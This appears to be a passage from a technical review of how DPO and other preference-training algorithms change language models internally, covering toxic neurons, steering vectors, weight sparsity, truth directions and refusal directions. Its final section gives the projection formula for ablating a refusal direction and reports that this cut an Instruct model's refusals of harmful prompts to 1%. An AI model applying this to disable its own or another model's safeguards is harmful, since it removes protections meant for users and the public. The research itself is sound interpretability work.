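DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but their neurons were less active on the toxic prompts. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had learned an offset, a small shift of the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys.

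For example, suppose the stream has only two dimensions and equals (1.0, 0.5), and a toxic neuron has the key (2, −1). The dot product is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which GELU turns into an activation of 1.40. If the neuron's value vector adds 2 to a swear word's logit per unit of activation, the neuron raises that logit by 2.8. Suppose DPO then leaves the neuron's key and value unchanged but adds the offset (−0.8, 0.2) to the stream, moving it to (0.2, 0.7). The dot product becomes 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and the activation −0.11, so the neuron now lowers the logit by about 0.2.

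Lee and colleagues traced the offset to changes in the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contribute to it because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt. Under GELU, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation, so its output changes in the opposite direction to its value vector. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and DPO changes its value vector by (0.008, −0.002), the neuron's output changes by (−0.0008, 0.0002). A thousand neurons like this produce the whole offset in the example.

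On this account, DPO leaves the ability to produce toxic text in the weights but makes the model less likely to use it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the change is thinly spread because the training objective penalises departures from the reference model, but they did not test this by training without the penalty. A low learning rate and a short run, discussed above, could have a similar effect.

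### How much the toxic neurons explain

*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxicity to the deactivation of toxic neurons. It reports an experiment that switched off the most toxic neurons. If silencing these neurons explained the reduction, doing so in the original model should lower toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

*Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching on the same GPT-2 model, running the original model with the 128 toxic neurons set to their activations after DPO. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.404. DPO itself lowered it to 0.208, so the patch reproduced 20% of DPO's effect. Only 36 of the 128 neurons had positive activations before DPO, so DPO could not have dampened the others.

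The same paper also gives a much lower figure, 4.9%, which comes from a calculation on the activations and does not involve generating any text. For each neuron, Yang and colleagues computed how much less it writes in the probe's direction w after DPO:

change_i = ( m_i,before · v_i,before − m_i,after · v_i,after ) · w / ‖w‖

They then added up the changes for the toxic neurons with dampened positive activations and divided the sum by the total reduction. This counts only what each neuron writes directly, while patching also includes the effects on later layers. The total appears to include only the neurons that write less toxicity after DPO, without subtracting the increases from neurons that write more. That makes the denominator larger than the net change and the toxic neurons' share smaller.

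The final version of the work, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025), extends the patching to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. Toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Andrew Lee, first author of the original study, is a co-author.

The 31.8% is harder to reconcile with these numbers. When Yang and colleagues zeroed all 128 neurons in GPT-2, they reproduced only 18% of DPO's effect, slightly less than with patching, even though ablation could exaggerate the neurons' role by setting an activation to zero whatever DPO did to it. Some toxic neurons have negative activations, which reduce toxicity, and zeroing removes those too. Zeroing only the neurons with positive activations reproduced 22%. The rest of the gap probably comes from which neurons count as toxic and how the experiment measured the reduction. *Ablation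 is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* appears to be an early version of the same project, so its figure is not independent evidence. Still, all the estimates attribute less than a third of the effect to the toxic neurons.

### Small shifts in most neurons

Most of the reduction comes from neurons that don't promote toxic words in any obvious way. After DPO, 58% of all MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium wrote less in the toxic direction, as did 52% to 53% in the three larger models. Nearly half the neurons wrote more in that direction, so DPO's effect is the total decrease minus the total increase, both of which are large. The size of a neuron's shift barely correlated with how closely its value vector matched the probe.

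Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that reduce toxicity into four groups. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points towards toxicity, so there are four combinations of signs:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
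| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

(The shares are of the neurons that write less toxicity after DPO.)

The negative groups are so large in GPT-2 medium because 87% of its neurons have negative activations on average, compared with about half in the other models. A larger group does not necessarily reduce toxicity more when patched. Patching only the neurons in the first row brought GPT-2's toxicity down to 0.335, nearly half of the reduction DPO achieved, while patching the much larger group in the last row brought it down only to 0.410.

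Patching all four groups lowered toxicity to 0.114, well below DPO's 0.208, because the patch left out the neurons that work against the reduction. Patching those neurons alone raised toxicity in all four models. Yang and colleagues chose the groups by whether their shifts reduced toxicity along the probe, which makes these results less surprising. The patches mainly confirm that the probe measures something that affects the text.

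In a better test, which used no information from the trained model, Yang and colleagues took the original models and changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, lowering the contributions towards toxicity and raising those away from it. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, and the models predicted ordinary text only slightly worse. However, their continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones less well than after DPO. Many tiny shifts are therefore enough to make a model much less toxic, although DPO's shifts evidently do less harm to other text.

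All of this depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three separate directions, for obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of GPT-2's value vectors pointed towards at least one of them and away from another, so the four groups no longer made sense. The finding that later layers contribute most may also be partly an artefact of taking the probe from the last layer.

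### The claim that DPO adds a vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, make a much simpler claim about DPO in general. They argue that it works like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour:

h_DPO(x) ≈ h_base(x) + α v

Here h(x) is the final hidden state, the residual stream from which the model predicts the next token. Their argument starts from the formula for that prediction. The log-probability of a token y is

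log π(y|x) = h(x) · e_y − log Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. For a chosen token c and a rejected token r after the same text, Z(x) cancels:

log π(c|x) − log π(r|x) = h(x) · (e_c − e_r)

The DPO loss falls as this gap grows. For any prompt, the change to h(x) that increases the gap fastest is a move along v = e_c − e_r. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes all hidden states in roughly the same direction.

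*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) contains an earlier form of the argument, in which one step of preference training with learning rate η is equivalent to steering with strength η. The equivalence holds if the step changes the representation directly, but real training takes many steps and changes weights, which all prompts share.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that v is fixed only for a fixed pair of tokens. If one training pair contrasts "work" with an obscenity and another contrasts "Paris" with "London", there is no reason for the two vectors to be parallel. For answers longer than one token, the formula holds exactly only at the first token where the answers differ. After that, the answers have different preceding text and therefore different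 hidden states. A common direction is plausible for toxicity, where many rejected tokens are swear words with similar embeddings, but much less plausible for general conversations, where the first difference can be almost any pair of words.

Raina and colleagues nevertheless found a common direction in general conversations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two public preference datasets and measured how DPO had moved the final hidden state on each held-out prompt. The cosine similarity between each shift and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. When they broke the shifts down into perpendicular directions, the second largest was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest, so the shifts were close to rank one, meaning they lay almost entirely along a single line. Adding a multiple of the preference vector to the base model's hidden states raised its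 answers' alignment scores and lowered their toxicity scores, but with larger multiples the answers began to drift off the subject.

This is good evidence that the shifts have a large common part, but weaker evidence for the gradient argument. The common part is a measured average and may have little to do with the embedding difference e_c − e_r. It could instead reflect a change in tone or format that suits most answers.

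The part of a shift that is not shared may also matter, because it would contain anything DPO does differently for different prompts. At a cosine of 0.94, about 88% of a shift's squared length lies along the average, leaving 12% in other directions. If no other direction is more than a tenth as large as the first, that 12% must be spread over a dozen or more directions.

### How many directions the shift uses

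Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found more than one important direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, once with SFT and once with DPO, and described the change at each layer as

x_after ≈ W x_before + b

They then counted the directions needed to account for most of W − I, the part of the change that depends on the input. After SFT the count was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. After DPO it was also low overall but kept rising up to the last layer. Raina and colleagues later reported the opposite pattern, with the shift narrowing to a single direction in the upper layers.

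The two results may be compatible, because the methods treat a constant vector differently. In Pan and colleagues' equation, a vector that DPO adds to every input is part of b and does not count as a direction. In the D-STEER analysis, the same vector would be the largest direction and would make the others look small. DPO could well produce both a large shift shared by all inputs and smaller changes that depend on the prompt.

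Such counts also depend on how researchers collect the activations. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) shows that running the trained model with its chat template but the base model on plain text multiplies the apparent number of directions by 2.0 to 3.9 and changes which direction appears most important.

A simple shift in activations does not imply a simple change in the weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) examined an SFT update that, by a common count, used 97% of the available directions, compared with 99.6% for pure noise. The update's largest direction accounted for only 4.2% of the total squared size, though this was 6.6 times the share in noise.

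### Many neurons, one displacement

The distributed shifts in the toxicity studies are compatible with a common vector. The residual stream sums the outputs of all the neurons, so thousands of small changes can add up to one consistent displacement. Lee and colleagues saw such a displacement at layer 19 of GPT-2. When Yang and colleagues patched the four groups with the same average activations for every prompt, toxicity fell further than it did with DPO, so a change that doesn't depend on the prompt may be enough to reduce toxicity alone. But the patching also lowered the overlap with real Wikipedia continuations from 0.193 to 0.171, while DPO left it at 0.195. The part of DPO's change that does depend on the prompt probably helps to preserve ordinary text.

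Direct steering reduced toxicity less than DPO did. Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity probe's direction at strengths chosen to protect text quality, and obtained 94% of DPO's reduction in Gemma 2 2B but only 55% in Mistral 7B. Steering with a different vector might have worked better.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of Llama 3 8B frozen and used a DPO-style loss to learn constant vectors for a few places in the network. The model had to answer from a supplied passage that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining. Its output contained the right answer 59% of the time before training, 89% after DPO and 82% with the vectors. When the output had to contain only the right answer, DPO scored 44% and the vectors scored zero. Applying the vectors only while the model read the prompt raised their score on this stricter measure to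 65%. Constant vectors can therefore match or beat DPO on a particular measure, but the results depend heavily on where and when they are applied.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each of the model's 32 attention layers helped or hindered the preferred answer, by removing one layer's output at a time. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, 8 layers switched between helping and hindering. After DPO, 11 layers still hindered the preferred answer. DPO must have changed some of the computation before the final hidden state. Adding a constant vector to that state could not cause the switches, because it would raise the preferred answer's lead by the same amount with or without a given layer.

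The claim therefore approximates DPO's average effect on the last hidden states but does not fully describe what DPO does. Raina and colleagues go further and conclude that DPO teaches models to behave as if they had certain values without believing in them. Their experiments measured displacements and scored answers, which do not show what a model believes. Supporting the broader view that post-training is superficial would require tests of what a model represents about truth, which the toxicity studies did not attempt.

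## Six preference algorithms compared from the inside

The toxicity studies all used DPO, but developers can choose from several other algorithms for training on preferences. If these change a network in different ways, findings about DPO may not hold for models trained by RLHF. Researchers often compare six:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the usual algorithm for the classic RLHF procedure. It limits how far each update can move the probabilities of the model's answers.
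- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also trains on the model's own answers, but samples several per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
- DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers and measures changes against a reference model.
- SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses pairs without a reference model. It compares the two answers' average log-probability per token.
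- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) imitates the chosen answers, as SFT does, and adds a penalty that pushes the rejected answers down. It has no reference model either.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, and can give the bad ones more weight.

With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the SimPO loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r|x) − γ )

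where γ is a lead that the chosen answer should reach. The ORPO loss is

loss = −(1/|y_c|) log π(y_c|x) − λ log σ( log odds(y_c|x) − log odds(y_r|x) )

where odds = p / (1 − p), p is the answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss.

### Readable preferences and better answers

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha and colleagues applied all six algorithms to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The data came from UltraFeedback, so answers counted as better if GPT-4 scored them higher. After training, they ran each model on 10,000 pairs of answers and subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They then used a probe at each layer to identify from the difference which answer was which.

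They also tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks in eight categories. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded 80 turns from each model. Each cell below gives the probe's accuracy at its best layer, followed by the MT-Bench score.

| | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% / 4.84 | 84.4% / 6.33 | 89.0% / 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6% / 4.94 | 84.7% / 6.23 | 89.0% / 7.37 |
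| SimPO | 76.6% / 4.59 | 84.6% / 6.62 | 89.1% / 7.33 |
| DPO | 76.7% / 4.70 | 80.3% / 6.45 | 84.7% / 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9% / 4.70 | 78.6% / 2.12 | 85.4% / 5.41 |
| GRPO | 81.8% / 4.69 | 94.6% / 6.36 | 94.8% / 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2% / 4.70 | 95.8% / 6.31 | 97.0% / 7.28 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to decode in all three models. PPO and SimPO changed the probe's accuracy by at most 0.3 points. DPO and ORPO lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen but had almost no effect in SmolLM3.

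Making preferences easier to decode did not improve the models' answers. KTO gave the most accurate probes but slightly lower MT-Bench scores in all three models, while DPO made preferences harder to decode in Llama and Qwen and slightly raised their scores. Differences this small mean little with 80 graded turns, but ORPO lowered Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12, with losses in every category. Llama could barely hold a conversation after ORPO, yet the probe could still pick the preferred answer 78.6% of the time from the model's activations as it read the answers.

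Sinha and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and crosscoders to explain these differences. They argue that DPO rotates features shared by the original and trained models, which damages the existing representation of preferences, that ORPO weakens those features, and that KTO keeps them and adds useful new ones.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so Llama's collapse may be due more to the size of the updates than to ORPO's objective. ORPO also combines SFT with preference training and is meant mainly for base models, but all three models here were already instruction-tuned. The study's "base" rows therefore describe finished assistants, and the results show the effect of a second round of preference training.

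KTO's high probe scores may come partly from the test data. The probes apparently used each algorithm's own version of UltraFeedback, and KTO's version consists of separately labelled answers, not pairs. Sinha and colleagues explain KTO's success by saying that it penalises bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones, but their settings gave both kinds the same weight. DPO and SimPO make a fairer comparison, since they shared a dataset and a learning rate. Llama's probe accuracy was 80.3% after DPO and 84.6% after SimPO. This suggests that the choice of objective can matter, although the two runs also cut off texts at different lengths.

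Training changed only the attention matrices, through small added matrices (LoRA), and left the MLP weights frozen. The changes that Lee and colleagues traced in the toxicity studies were in the MLP weights, so this experiment could not have reproduced them.

The evidence from sparse autoencoders is weaker still. Each autoencoder was trained on 200,000 tokens, compared with 100 million for the Gemma crosscoder described above. At 2,048 tokens per batch, one pass takes about 98 batches, so it would end before the planned 100-batch warmup of the learning rate. The reported settings also can't all be right, because the dictionary reportedly has 4,096 entries but the study follows features with numbers such as 15,132 and 6,910.

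In Llama, total feature activation was about four times as high with KTO and ORPO as with the other algorithms. The study also concludes from this that KTO and ORPO concentrate preferences in a few strong features, but most of the difference probably comes from comparing different layers. KTO and ORPO were measured at layers 24 and 25, and the others at layers 11 to 13. In Qwen, where both models were measured at layer 24, the total was 600 for the KTO model and 573 for the original.

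The crosscoders have a similar problem. They sort features by the trained model's share of the combined length of each feature's two directions, one per model. The share is 0.5 when both are equally long. In almost every run, a feature counted as specific to the trained model if its share exceeded 0.5, whereas the Gemma study's threshold corresponds to a share of about 0.83. About 95% of the crosscoder features were also dead, meaning they never became active. The probe scores are therefore much better evidence than the account of rotated and weakened features.

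### Learning from fresh answers

PPO and GRPO are online algorithms, which means the model keeps writing new answers during training and learns from their scores. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, tested whether this changes a model's internals differently than DPO does. They compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after training for mathematics. Two were trained with GRPO, one with PPO and one with DPO.

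The method treats each attention or MLP block as a node and each connection from one block's output to a later block's input as an edge. Removing an edge would change the model's loss, and a gradient gives a cheap estimate of that change:

importance ≈ −( ∇_H L · O )

Here O is the earlier block's output, H is the later block's input, and L is the loss on the model's own answer. The researchers used only problems that a model solved both before and after training, and analyzed the first part of each answer.

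On GSM8K, using the first half of an average-length answer, the mean size of the edge scores rose by 13% with GRPO in DeepSeek-Math and by 20% with PPO in Mistral, but fell by 1% with DPO in Qwen2.5. The scores also became more varied after PPO and GRPO in most of the tests, while DPO made them more varied on some datasets and less varied on others. Like the online algorithms, DPO made the network depend less on a few exceptionally strong edges.

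Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to sampling. An online algorithm trains the model on many new solutions to each problem, which may activate little-used pathways, whereas DPO uses only two stored answers at a time.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only one DPO model, which isn't enough to establish it. No other model started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the difference could come from that checkpoint or from the training data. The DPO model also improved as much as the others, so stronger pathways are evidently not necessary for such a gain. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 75.7 to 82.6, while DeepSeek-Math rose from 46.2 to 52.6 with GRPO.

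A further experiment varied the randomness of the answers during GRPO-style training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Edge scores grew more with moderate randomness than with high randomness, and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% instead of stalling around 36.5%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger pathways improve performance, but noisier answers could harm learning and separately limit the internal changes. The result also shows that more varied sampling does not always strengthen pathways.

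Two feature-level studies from 2026 examine reinforcement learning with checkable answers rather than preferences. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints of a run, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. They compared how features changed under GRPO and under two simpler online algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. The changes were positively correlated for every pair of runs, with an average correlation of 0.42. Among the most-changed features, the overlap between REINFORCE and GRPO was 61% for weakened features and 28% for strengthened ones. Related online algorithms therefore seem to change a model in broadly similar ways.

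In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed features more gradually and kept more of the original ones. The models also differed on tests unrelated to the training. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6 before training, 30.1 after SFT and 76.1 after reinforcement learning.

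The crosscoders in this study used the L1 penalty that produced so many false chat-only features in Gemma, so Shi and colleagues may have overcounted the new features, perhaps more so after SFT, which changed the model more. Their intervention results are better evidence that some of the features matter. Disabling a small set of them made the reinforcement-learning model worse on several kinds of task, and strengthening them improved the base model.

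### Which layers change

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues that preference training acts mainly through the middle of the network. Chaudhury used activation patching to copy activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much more probable the preferred answer became than the rejected one on 80 human-labelled pairs. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and a regression singled out layer 8 of 16.

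The regression is weak support for this claim. It predicts the effect of patching from how far apart the two models' activations are at each layer, using LASSO, which tends to keep one of several related predictors and set the others' coefficients to zero. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so layer 8's coefficient may reflect the effect of nearby layers. That coefficient was also negative, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. The comparison also doesn't isolate preference training, because the Instruct model differs from the base model by all of its post-training.

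The probe results in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* are less uniform. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, preferences were easiest to decode at layer 11 before training and after PPO or SimPO, at layer 13 after DPO or GRPO, and at layers 24 and 25 after KTO and ORPO. In the other two models, which have 36 layers, the best layer was always between 18 and 25. Some of the best layers differ by up to three in another table in the paper, so the peaks are probably not sharp. The best layer is also only where preferences are easiest to decode, and training may have changed the weights elsewhere.

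Du and colleagues found the largest changes near the output. In a 28-layer Qwen model, the biggest shift in any feature grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Small changes from every layer accumulate in the residual stream, so this pattern can arise without large weight changes in the late layers.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of released checkpoints, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Training with the six algorithms or with PRIME, another online method, left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT.

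The choice of preference algorithm explains little of this range. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. KTO left 81.2% unchanged in one model and 96.0% in another. Nearly all layers and matrices had similar proportions of changed weights, which is also evidence against a change confined to the middle of the network.

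Different algorithms tend to change some of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same SFT model once with DPO and once with PRIME, using different data. Of the weights that DPO changed, PRIME also changed 59.1%, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. They also repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that the first run had changed. The new model averaged 41.9 on five tests, compared with 40.3 for the original. The two models matched on 94.0% of their weights, but much of that agreement is automatic because most of the weights were frozen in the second run.

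The penalty for departing from the reference model does not seem to cause the sparsity. A GRPO run left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training text, because fewer weights need to change when a model trains on text it would probably have written itself. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, so SFT does not always produce dense updates. DPO on unfamiliar text left few weights unchanged in a model called Zephyr (6.8% in the paper's main text, 7.7% in a table).

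The Zephyr comparison is ambiguous. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as DPO without earlier SFT, but Zephyr's developers did run SFT first, and the paper does not identify the starting checkpoint. If that was the original Mistral base model, the count also includes the changes from SFT. The result for SFT on a model's own answers is better evidence that the source of the text matters.

### Updates lost to rounding

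Many of the unchanged weights may have received updates too small to store. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest update that changes a stored weight at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size.

For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. With the Adam optimiser, one step typically changes a weight by about the learning rate or less. The reproduction of Olmo 3's training described above used a learning rate of 0.00008 for SFT, so a single step could be enough to change the stored weight. Its rate for DPO was 0.000001, so it would take about 80 full-sized steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights where such small steps can add up, but steps in opposite directions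 cancel out.

So rounding can explain much of the gap between SFT and preference training, even if the model learns the same things from both objectives. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounted for the number format when counting unchanged weights and still found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. This confirms that the stored models differ, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself selects a small part of the network. A fair test would use the same learning rate and number of steps for both methods and save the weights at higher precision.

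The unchanged share in the original count also depends on the tolerance. When Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, the share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for a PPO model and from 96.0% to 71.8% for a KTO model. It fell less, from 81.4% to 76.0%, for the smaller Tulu model trained with DPO.

The rounding and familiar-text explanations may both be right. Familiar text probably gives weaker or less consistent updates, so fewer weights accumulate enough change to cross the rounding threshold. Either way, an unchanged weight doesn't guarantee an unchanged computation, because the weight may now receive different activations from earlier layers.

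### Human and AI labels

Comparisons of RLHF and RLAIF have focused on the models' answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a direct comparison from 2024 in which people had no significant preference between the two on summaries and helpful conversation, but rated the RLAIF model as more harmless. The same review describes human labels as noisy but less biased, and AI labels as consistent but more biased. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also warns that an AI judge's bias and overconfidence can distort the training objective.

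No controlled study appears to have compared what human and AI labels change inside a network. Chaudhury tested models on human-labelled pairs, and Sinha and colleagues trained models on GPT-4's labels, but the two experiments also differ in their models, training and methods, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of the label source.

A suitable experiment would train two copies of one SFT model on the same pairs of answers, using human labels for one and AI labels for the other. If both copies were trained with DPO and identical settings, they could differ only because of the pairs that the human and AI labelers ranked differently. Several more runs, each using labels from different people, would show how much of the difference comes from ordinary human disagreement.

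## Truth, authorship and refusal: what a model represents and what it answers

In the toxicity experiments, DPO made the model less likely to produce toxic text without removing its ability to do so. *LIMA* (2023) makes a similar but much broader claim about all post-training. Under its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. The researchers collected 1,000, with varied prompts and answers in a uniform style.

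### What the hypothesis predicts

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis point to how little it takes to adapt a base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, cite successes from fine-tuning on a few examples, from training added weights that make up less than 1% of the model, and from a well-designed prompt with no training.

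Critics point to the limits of such small changes. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law, and that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model gains when training changes only its output layer. Such changes made models safer and less toxic, but a gap remained on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

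These disagreements arise partly because the original hypothesis doesn't define knowledge or ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace both with a measurable quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. On GSM8K, none of the tested base models scored above 29.6% without adaptation, but a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that.

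Post-training greatly reduced the program size needed for good performance. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs larger than about one kilobyte. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% in a smaller model, SmolLM3. That increase is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, although a better program for the base model might exist, and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

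The hypothesis predicts that post-training leaves the model's internal representation of a text largely unchanged. It would be weakened if directions found in the base model stopped working in models trained from it, or if the base model acquired a trained behaviour merely by receiving the trained model's representation of the text.

### Facts and truth directions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the developers' Instruct versions and with versions that had only SFT. Other teams made the SFT versions, which are not earlier stages of the Instruct models, so a difference between the SFT and Instruct versions does not measure the effect of preference training.

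To find where in a model facts affect its answer, researchers paired statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced its activations at one layer and token with those from the true statement, and recorded the logarithm of P(TRUE) / P(FALSE). They repeated this for every layer and token to map which activations influenced the answer, and found them mainly at the subject, the object and the last token. The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets in both model families, including a dataset of facts from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

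The correlations somewhat overstate the agreement because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, which hides small differences. Even so, single cells differed by up to half the scale. Base activations almost always worked when patched into the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. The old representations evidently remain usable after post-training, which also adds some that the base model cannot use.

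They then computed a truth direction for each model by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. When used as a probe on the Llama Instruct model's activations, the base model's direction classified them about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. Across six datasets, it did between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better.

The base direction also worked for steering. With P for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on false statements, the measure of success was

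intervention effect = ( P after − P before ) / ( 1 − P before )

If adding the direction raises P from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44 / 1.8 = 0.8, or 80% of the largest possible change. A matching formula applies to steering from true to false. In the Llama Instruct model, the effect was 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction and 0.62 to 0.88 with its own.

This is good evidence that the base model's truth direction survives post-training, at least for simple affirmative statements. None of the six datasets consisted of negated statements. For those, as shown below, the same kind of direction behaves quite differently before and after SFT.

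### Refusal directions and entropy neurons

The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, again as a difference of averages. To suppress refusal of harmful requests, they removed the direction r from the activations at every layer:

h_new = h − r̂ ( r̂ · h )

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. To provoke refusal of harmless requests, they added r at one layer. They then counted the answers to 100 prompts of each kind that opened with phrases such as "I can't".

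| Llama 3.1 8B model and source of direction | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, no intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT, own direction | 79% | 100% |
| SFT, base direction | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct, no intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct, own direction | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct, SFT direction | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct, base direction | 95% | 8% |

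The base direction hardly affected the Instruct model but made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have weakened the Instruct model's tendency to refuse. Comparing these two models cannot test this, because different teams trained them on different data. But the SFT direction worked well in the Instruct model, so post-training without any preference stage can produce a refusal direction very similar to the Instruct model's.

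Removing the base direction did not stop the SFT model from refusing, but this is weak evidence against transfer, because removing that model's own direction reduced refusals only to 79%. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%; earlier work had found several chat-specific refusal features in the smaller 2B model. But in a small Qwen model, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. The paper counts this too as a failed transfer.

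It isn't clear that the base direction represents refusal. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so its direction may mostly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers also took the base and Instruct directions from different token positions, which could make the two look less alike. Earlier work had found that an Instruct model's refusal direction can make a base model refuse. A base model can therefore turn this signal into a refusal, even if harmful requests rarely produce it before post-training.

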